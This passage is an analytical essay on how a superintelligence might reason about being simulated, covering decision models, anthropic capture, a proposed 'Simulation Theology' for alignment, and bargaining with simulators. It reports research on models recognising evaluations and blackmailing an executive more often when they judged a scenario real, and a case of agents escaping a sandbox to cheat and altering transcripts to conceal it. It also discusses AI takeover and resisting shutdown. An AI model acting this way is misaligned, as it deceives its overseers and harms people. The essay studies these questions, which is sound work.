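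If the simulators saved computation by not fully simulating computers, people inside the simulation might be able to tell. Bitcoin miners know how many attempts their machines make and how often they should succeed, so someone would eventually notice if the largest networks began to succeed less often than chance predicts. They would suspect faulty chips first, and simulators who foresaw the problem would have no reason to let it happen. People could also keep building larger networks until something went wrong, but they would find the limit only by exceeding it. If the simulators then restored an earlier state of the world, nobody would remember where the limit was.

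## How a superintelligence might weigh the risk

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human in practically every field, could build bigger computing networks and better detectors than people can. If these are dangerous in a simulated world, a superintelligence would probably be the first to face the danger. Its willingness to take the risk would depend partly on how likely it thought it was to be in a simulation, and it could reasonably put that probability higher than we do.

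### Why an AI might suspect a simulation

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if older civilizations simulate superintelligences at all, most of the simulated ones are probably young. A new superintelligence uses a small part of one planet's resources, so an older civilization that controlled whole galaxies could simulate it with very little computation. Simulating one that has spread through space would take far more.

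Turchin and colleagues expect three kinds of simulation to be among the most common: those that center on one person and need little computing power, those meant to bring back the dead, and those that model how the first artificial general intelligence came about. They call the last kind singularity simulations, after the period of extremely rapid change that many people expect superintelligence to set off. They think simulators would end most singularity simulations after modeling that period, or after modeling a catastrophe that prevented it.

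In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin (2025) suggest that our simulator is a paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. As it spread through space, it might meet other superintelligences. It would want to know in advance what they valued, so that it could decide how many resources to devote to weapons and whether it could trade. There are far fewer evolved species than kinds of superintelligence, so it would make sense to simulate the species and record which superintelligences they build. Miller and Turchin think this would explain why we live just before superintelligence arrives.

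The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because somebody in base reality also has to live through those years. It favors the simulation hypothesis only if simulators concentrate on that period. In that case, however, an AI has somewhat more reason than we do to think it is simulated. The AI is what the simulator wants to record, while the simulator might get away with sketching most of the people, perhaps without giving them experiences. A person who has experiences would then have some evidence that she is not in one of these simulations. (The simulator could not sketch the people who design the AI so easily, since their decisions determine what it turns out to value.)

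None of this would justify near-certainty. Bostrom thinks we don't have very strong evidence for or against any of the three alternatives in his argument, and a superintelligence would face the same three alternatives.

AIs also have a more ordinary reason for suspicion, because developers do put them in artificial settings. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

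Models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive who planned to replace the model was having an affair. When told to consider first whether the situation was a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. Newer models may behave differently.

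A model can suspect that it is being tested without believing that the universe is simulated. The model with the invented mailbox runs on an ordinary computer in our world, and so do the tests, which are run by people who live here too. Its training data may describe their company and methods, which would give it evidence about what they want. If they stop the test, only the test ends. The model could be 99 per cent sure that the mailbox was fake and still have no reason to expect cosmic rays to show signs of a grid.

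The two suspicions would be more alike if developers could build a test that contained a whole world. Anyone about to release a superintelligence would like to watch it run a simulated planet first, and a superintelligence that knew this might wonder whether it was still being tested. But the developers would need to fool a mind much more capable than their own without help from a superintelligence they trusted, which older civilizations would already have.

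### Anthropic capture

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how the possibility of being simulated might affect an AI that was able to take over the world. If the AI thought that simulators might be watching and would reward it for cooperating with its makers, it might cooperate even though nobody in its own world could force it to. Bostrom called this anthropic capture. It could work even if no simulators existed, as long as the AI gave enough weight to the possibility that they did.

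The idea is older than the book. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a post on LessWrong, traces it to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 to SL4, an early online forum about superintelligence. Nelson proposed that people promise that, if they built a friendly AI, they would have it simulate the hostile ones they might have built instead. A hostile AI that knew of the promise could not rule out that it was in one of those simulations.

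Whether anthropic capture works depends on what the AI wants. An AI whose only goal is to keep one greenhouse at 20 degrees for a million years would need very few resources, and seizing the galaxy would make the greenhouse only slightly safer. If it thinks there is an even chance that it is simulated, and that simulators may end the world of an AI that seizes power, it has much more to lose than to gain and would do better to cooperate.

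A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, may act as if no simulators existed, even if it thinks it is almost certainly simulated. In base reality, it could turn billions of galaxies into paper clips. In a simulation, it can make only as many as the simulators' computer has room for, and it may not count simulated paper clips at all. Nearly everything it could achieve therefore depends on its being in base reality, however unlikely it thinks that is.

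Anthropic capture also requires the AI to have some idea of what the simulators would reward. Bostrom supposed that the AI would expect them to reward cooperation. An AI that believed in Miller and Turchin's simulator would think the simulator wanted an accurate record of what AIs do when left alone, so it would have no reason to behave better than it otherwise would.

### Near and far

In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Brian Tomasik asked how the possibility of being simulated should affect people who want to do as much good as they can. Some of them think the far future matters almost infinitely more than the present because so many more beings could live in it, a view Tomasik calls future fanaticism. He objects that if we live in one of many short-lived simulations, we may be unable to improve the far future, but helping people now helps the people in every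 copy.

The main step in the calculation is simple. Suppose the future will contain R times as much computation as it takes to simulate our century once, and its inhabitants spend a fraction f of it on doing so. There will then be f × R copies of our century. An act that improves the far future affects R units, while an act that helps people today does so in f × R copies at once. If the two acts are otherwise equally effective, the first is more important by a factor of

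R / (f × R) = 1 / f

The size of the future cancels out. If our successors spend a millionth of their computation on simulating us, the far future is only a million times as important, however large R is. Tomasik's rough estimate still favored the far future by several orders of magnitude, but he thought it too uncertain to settle the matter.

Because of this calculation, a superintelligence that wants everything has a reason to care about its simulated copies. Each copy may have almost nothing to lose, but there may be so many copies that their combined loss is significant.

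### A model of the decision

Suppose that a superintelligence is considering an experiment that might lead simulators to end its world. Let N be the odds that it is simulated (N to 1), q the chance that the experiment would end the simulation, L what it would lose in that case, and G what it would gain from the experiment in base reality. If we ignore anything it might gain inside a simulation, running the experiment is better than refraining by

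(G − N × q × L) / (N + 1)

The AI should therefore refrain when

N × q × L > G

In base reality, the experiment can only give what Greene calls the boring result, so G is small unless the same equipment can be used to answer other questions.

Let 1 be the value of everything the AI could achieve in base reality. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be in a simulation or in base reality, so N = 1, and it puts q at one in a million and G at one billionth. The AI with the greenhouse can meet its goal as fully inside a simulation as outside, so L = 1. Then N × q × L is 10^-6, a thousand times larger than G, so the AI refrains.

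An AI that wants everything may value one simulated world at only 10^-20 of what it could have in base reality. Then N × q × L is 10^-26, far smaller than G, so the AI proceeds. With these numbers, it would refrain only if N, the number of simulated AIs for every unsimulated one, exceeded 10^17.

That looks impossibly high, but Tomasik's reasoning shows how it could happen. If each simulation is worth 10^-20 of the resources in base reality because that is what it uses, 10^17 of them use one thousandth of those resources. In general, N × L is the share f that superintelligences spend on simulating AIs like this one, and the rule becomes

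f × q > G

The AI should refrain if it expects superintelligences like itself to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on such simulations. It could judge this by considering what it would do in their place. But if it does not value anything inside a simulation, L is zero and it should proceed however many copies of it exist.

Turchin and colleagues' singularity simulations make this harder to apply, because the same theory that raises N also lowers L. If simulators routinely end these worlds within a year of the first superintelligence, the greenhouse AI has at most one year to lose in a simulation instead of a million. Its L falls to one millionth, and it should go ahead unless N is above 1,000. An AI almost certain it lived in such a simulation should still refrain, because it would expect to gain next to nothing from the experiment.

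Refraining may carry a danger of its own, as Braddon-Mitchell and Latham pointed out about people who never test. Let r be the extra chance that simulators will end the world if the AI refrains. The AI should then refrain only when

N × (q − r) × L > G

For the greenhouse AI with a million years to lose, q is still one in a million. If r is half of that, the left side is 5 × 10^-7 and the AI should still refrain. If r is two in a million, the left side is −10^-6 and the AI should run the experiment even if it would learn nothing. The answer changes when r reaches 9.99 × 10^-7, just below q. An AI that cannot tell which of these chances is larger is as clueless as a human laboratory.

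### Using old data, waiting, or never testing

The AI might be able to look for a grid in cosmic rays just by searching existing observatory records more thoroughly than people have. That would avoid the danger of forcing the simulation's program into an unusual state.

Finding the answer can still be dangerous even if it comes from old data. A human laboratory that kept its discovery secret might leave history almost unchanged. But if simulators are studying the AI itself, they lose the behavior they wanted to observe as soon as the AI makes the discovery, even if it tells nobody. The AI could decide beforehand to act exactly as it would have without the discovery, but then the discovery would have no practical use.

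Postponing the experiment would give the AI time to think. If most simulations of its period end early, surviving the delay would also be evidence that it is in base reality. Suppose that only one simulation in 10,000 is still running after a century, and that the AI began with even odds of being simulated. After it survives a century, those odds fall to one in 10,000. For the greenhouse AI, N × q × L is then 10^-10, below the gain of 10^-9, so it can run the experiment. If G stays the same, the AI has lost only a century's use of the result.

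This works less well against patient simulators, who may have kept their worlds running to see whether the AI would test. Suppose q among the surviving simulations is one in 10,000. Then N × q × L is 10^-8, and the AI should keep waiting. Waiting another century would help only if many of those simulations ended in that time.

If the AI never tests, it gives up G for good. That loss would hardly matter to the greenhouse AI. But for an AI that wants everything, a billionth of everything could be several galaxies, and it would need a better reason to give them up than a danger it cannot estimate.

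Spreading through space would not protect a superintelligence from the end of a simulation. An AI with copies around a thousand stars could survive a war or an asteroid, but in a simulation the same computer runs every copy, so they would all end together. If the simulation fills in detail only on demand, visiting those stars would also increase the computer's load.

### Whether intelligence helps without evidence

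A superintelligence would understand the physics of the problem better than we do. It might prove that every workable simulation of the known laws leaves some trace, or that none has to. It could calculate the resources a given design would require from the simulators, and look for flaws in Greene's argument and the replies to it. It might also be better than we are at predicting posthuman motives, because it may soon have the means to run simulations of its own. It could partly work out what a superintelligence would do with a spoiled run by examining its own plans, while people have to guess about a mind unlike theirs.

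However, the AI can learn about the simulators from its own plans only if the simulators are like it, and no amount of thought can show that they are. Birch's objection applies here too, because whatever the AI knows about minds and computers comes from a world that may itself be simulated. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why we are entitled to any views in advance about simulators' aims and interests. He also points out that there may be no simulators, since the computers might have formed by random fluctuations of matter.

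More intelligence could even make the AI less certain, because it might think of many motives for ending a world or keeping one running, but still have no data for weighing them.

The LessWrong post *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* goes further, describing simulators who delete evidence of the outside world from mathematics and logic. Simulators could make an invalid proof look valid whenever the AI considers it, though it is hard to see how anyone could change which proofs are actually valid. Greater intelligence would not make the AI safer, because the simulators would be tampering with that intelligence.

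These answers concern different parts of the problem. Intelligence should help an AI judge whether an experiment could reveal a simulation and how simulators like itself would respond. It helps much less in estimating how likely such simulators are compared with all others. In the model, an AI could know G precisely and still have no good estimate of q.

### Giving an AI the belief on purpose

If an AI can be restrained by the belief that it may be simulated, its developers might want to teach it that belief. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes doing this with a constructed worldview he calls Simulation Theology. He took its structure from robotics, where engineers train thousands of virtual robots in simulation and transfer what the robots learn to a physical machine.

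In Simulation Theology, our universe is a training run of this kind, and the people are the robots. A "Higher-Level Optimizer" in base reality uses each human life to improve a shared network, which it will eventually use in its own world. It needs people to make free and varied choices, because forced or uniform lives would give it useless data. The AI contributes no training data, and the optimizer has no reason to remove it from the simulation. If the AI ruined humanity, the run would become worthless and the optimizer would probably end it, which would also end the AI.

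Habdank wants to give the AI a purpose, a stake and an observer together, because he thinks each would fail alone. An AI that behaves well only because it believes it is being watched may stop when it no longer believes this. An AI that knows its survival depends on humanity may still gamble that nobody will notice one betrayal. His optimizer can see everything in the simulation's present state, including the AI's plans, but not the future, because the simulation has not computed it yet.

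Habdank gives a rule much like the one in the model above. Let p be the AI's credence in the theology, q the chance that a harmful plan would lead the optimizer to intervene or end the run, L the value of the run continuing and G the gain from the plan. The plan is irrational when

p × q × L > G

He adds that the AI cannot know how much harm the optimizer tolerates, so it cannot calculate that any particular harm is safe to cause. He therefore thinks even a moderate credence could deter the AI.

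The rule can fail to deter an AI if any one factor is small enough. If p is one in a hundred and q is one in a thousand, L has to be more than 100,000 times G. That may be true of an AI with modest goals that wants to survive. An AI that cares only about what it could do with the resources of base reality may place almost no value on a simulated run, and such AIs are among those people most want to restrain. Habdank includes humanity's survival in L to the degree that the AI shares the theology's purpose, but an AI that strongly shared it would need little deterring.

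His point about unknown tolerance is also inconclusive, because an AI that cannot estimate q has no more reason to set it high than low. The AI can also invent rival theologies, such as one in which the optimizer is training the AI and people are part of the training environment. The analogy with robotics supports that version at least as well, since the minds that engineers train in simulation today are artificial. Habdank admits that he made humanity the purpose of the run because it serves alignment, not because robotics or optimization theory requires it.

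Habdank's four ethical conditions make it harder for the AI to give the worldview a high credence. The worldview must not contradict anything people know, the AI must learn that the worldview is a constructed hypothesis, the AI must describe it truthfully to users who ask, and the developers must publish it. These are good conditions, but an AI that knows people chose a story for its effect has little reason to believe the story. Habdank replies that deterrence does not require certainty and that experiments can measure how much of the effect remains.

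Nobody has trained the theology into a model yet. Habdank reports no results and describes every claim about its effects as a hypothesis. He proposes comparing nine versions of the same model. One gets no further training, one is trained on the full theology, and one on an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to alignment. Others are trained on only part of the idea, such as the observer without consequences or a plain statement that human flourishing matters. Another is trained on the same commitments written as bare rules. Habdank says the theology's structure needs reconsidering if any of the other trained versions does as well as the full theology. A first round could be run without training by putting each text in a system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation, though the model might only role-play what the prompt describes.

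Habdank lists nine ways the idea could go wrong. An AI might decide that suffering makes good training data, or resist being switched off because it thinks the simulation needs it. It might claim to believe the theology without believing it. Someone might gain control of the AI by pretending to speak for the optimizer. Habdank's main safeguard is a rule that nobody inside the simulation, including the AI, can know what the optimizer wants in enough detail to claim its authority. The theology can affect the AI's behavior only if the AI reasons about the optimizer's wishes, so the AI would have to keep accepting the rule while doing that reasoning.

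Habdank's own evidence also includes a case that is a problem for his argument. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, largely to cheat on their tasks. An investigation by the evaluation group METR found that agents knew the activity was unethical, and that some tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had seen. Those agents presumably expected somebody to read the transcripts, and this led them to conceal information rather than be honest. Habdank would answer that nobody can conceal anything from his optimizer, but this helps only if the AI believes in the optimizer firmly enough.

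Habdank warns that new evidence could lower an AI's credence in the theology and weaken its good behavior. Developers who relied on the theology might therefore prefer that nobody test whether the world is simulated. A cosmic-ray test that found nothing would hardly lower that credence, though, because a null result is weak evidence against a simulation. A positive result would make a simulation much more likely, but it would fit Miller and Turchin's paperclip maximizer just as well as an optimizer that values free human lives.

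### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for whatever being or beings have the greatest influence on the cosmos as a whole. They might be simulators, superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, or gods. If such a host exists, it may have preferences about how newcomers behave, or its members may have agreed on norms. Bostrom argues that we may then have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms and is a good citizen of the cosmos.

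This makes people less important than Habdank's theology does. Bostrom thinks insisting that our own norms prevail everywhere could be objectionable and unwise, and compares it to selfishness in a person. He recommends humility, since we would be among the least powerful members of any such society.

A superintelligence that wanted to be a good cosmic citizen would ask whether the host objected to a simulation test before running one. Bostrom's proposal gives it a reason to care about the host's view but no way to learn it. The host's norms might forbid testing whether the world is simulated, or they might require every young civilization to find out. A superintelligence could try to work out which norms powerful beings would agree on, just as people can work out that traders in any country will need some rule about theft. It is much less clear that those beings would need a rule about simulation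 tests, such as those that use cosmic-ray detectors.

### Bargaining with the simulators

Some people hope that we, or a superintelligence, could make a deal with the people outside the simulation. This goes further than expecting an AI to behave cautiously because it may be simulated. The usual proposal concerns a hostile AI that has taken over the world and could spare humanity while giving up very little. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so an AI that built collectors around the Sun would lose roughly that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us.

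Suppose half of all civilizations build a friendly superintelligence and half a hostile one, and each friendly superintelligence runs two simulations of a hostile takeover. Then there are two simulated hostile AIs for every real one. If the simulators promise resources in base reality to hostile AIs that spare humanity, a hostile AI should accept whenever twice the reward exceeds what it would lose by sparing humanity. A reward of just over 2.25 × 10^-10 of a star's output would be enough. Even a paperclip maximizer has a reason to accept, because the reward would let it make real paper clips. This avoids the weakness in anthropic capture, at least if the AI believes somebody will keep the promise.

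In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares argues against the hope that decision theory will save us. One objection to the deal is that the friendly civilizations have to guess which hostile AI to simulate. If a trillion kinds might arise and they simulate two at random, they are very unlikely to pick any particular kind. But base reality would also produce only one of the trillion, so any particular kind is unlikely to exist there too. When a hostile AI estimates whether it is simulated, these two improbabilities roughly cancel if the simulators' guesses match the AIs that civilizations really build. If the simulators guess badly, the objection still holds.

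The dispute revived in 2026 after the blogger Scott Alexander assigned a high probability to our living in a simulation connected to the arrival of AI. He treated his own closeness to that event as evidence and reportedly thought the only argument against the idea was that it was too weird. A writer on LessWrong replied that we might be simulated but denied that this gives us anyone to bargain with.

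According to the reply, a mature civilization could simulate conscious beings in many kinds of world, and a world with visible gods or no history would be recognizable as a simulation. Ours has a coherent past going back to the Big Bang, as an unsimulated world would, so we should lower our credence that it is simulated. This is correct, but how far we should lower it depends on the numbers. If there are a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, and only one in a thousand of them lives in a world as coherent as ours, the odds that we are simulated are still 1,000 to 1.

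The reply also questioned whether being close to the arrival of AI is a coincidence that needs explaining. The curiosity that leads people to work on AI also leads them to read about simulations. This explains why readers of such blogs often work in AI, but it doesn't explain why any of us were born in this century.

The reply's strongest objection is that bargaining works only if somebody is listening to us and our requests can change that person's mind, which doesn't follow from our being simulated. Its further objection is that if the simulators were kind enough to care about our pleas, we probably wouldn't be here. A believer in bargaining could answer that a deal requires only self-interest, not kindness, but we would still have to offer something the simulators couldn't just take.

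*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter by Miller and Turchin, shows how hard it is to persuade a simulator. The letter asks the supposed simulator to keep the world running and mentions what the simulator could learn by cataloguing the superintelligences that species like ours create. But the simulator already has every record of our world. It can also predict that some of the people it simulates will write to it, and if it wanted undisturbed data, it would have reason not to let their letters influence it.

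A superintelligence might have more to offer its simulators, such as a promise to run its own simulations as it hopes they run theirs. Before a risky experiment, it could also announce its plan and invite anyone outside to object. This would take almost no effort, but it would learn little from silence, which could mean that there are no simulators, that nobody is listening, or that the simulators want to see what it does without an answer.
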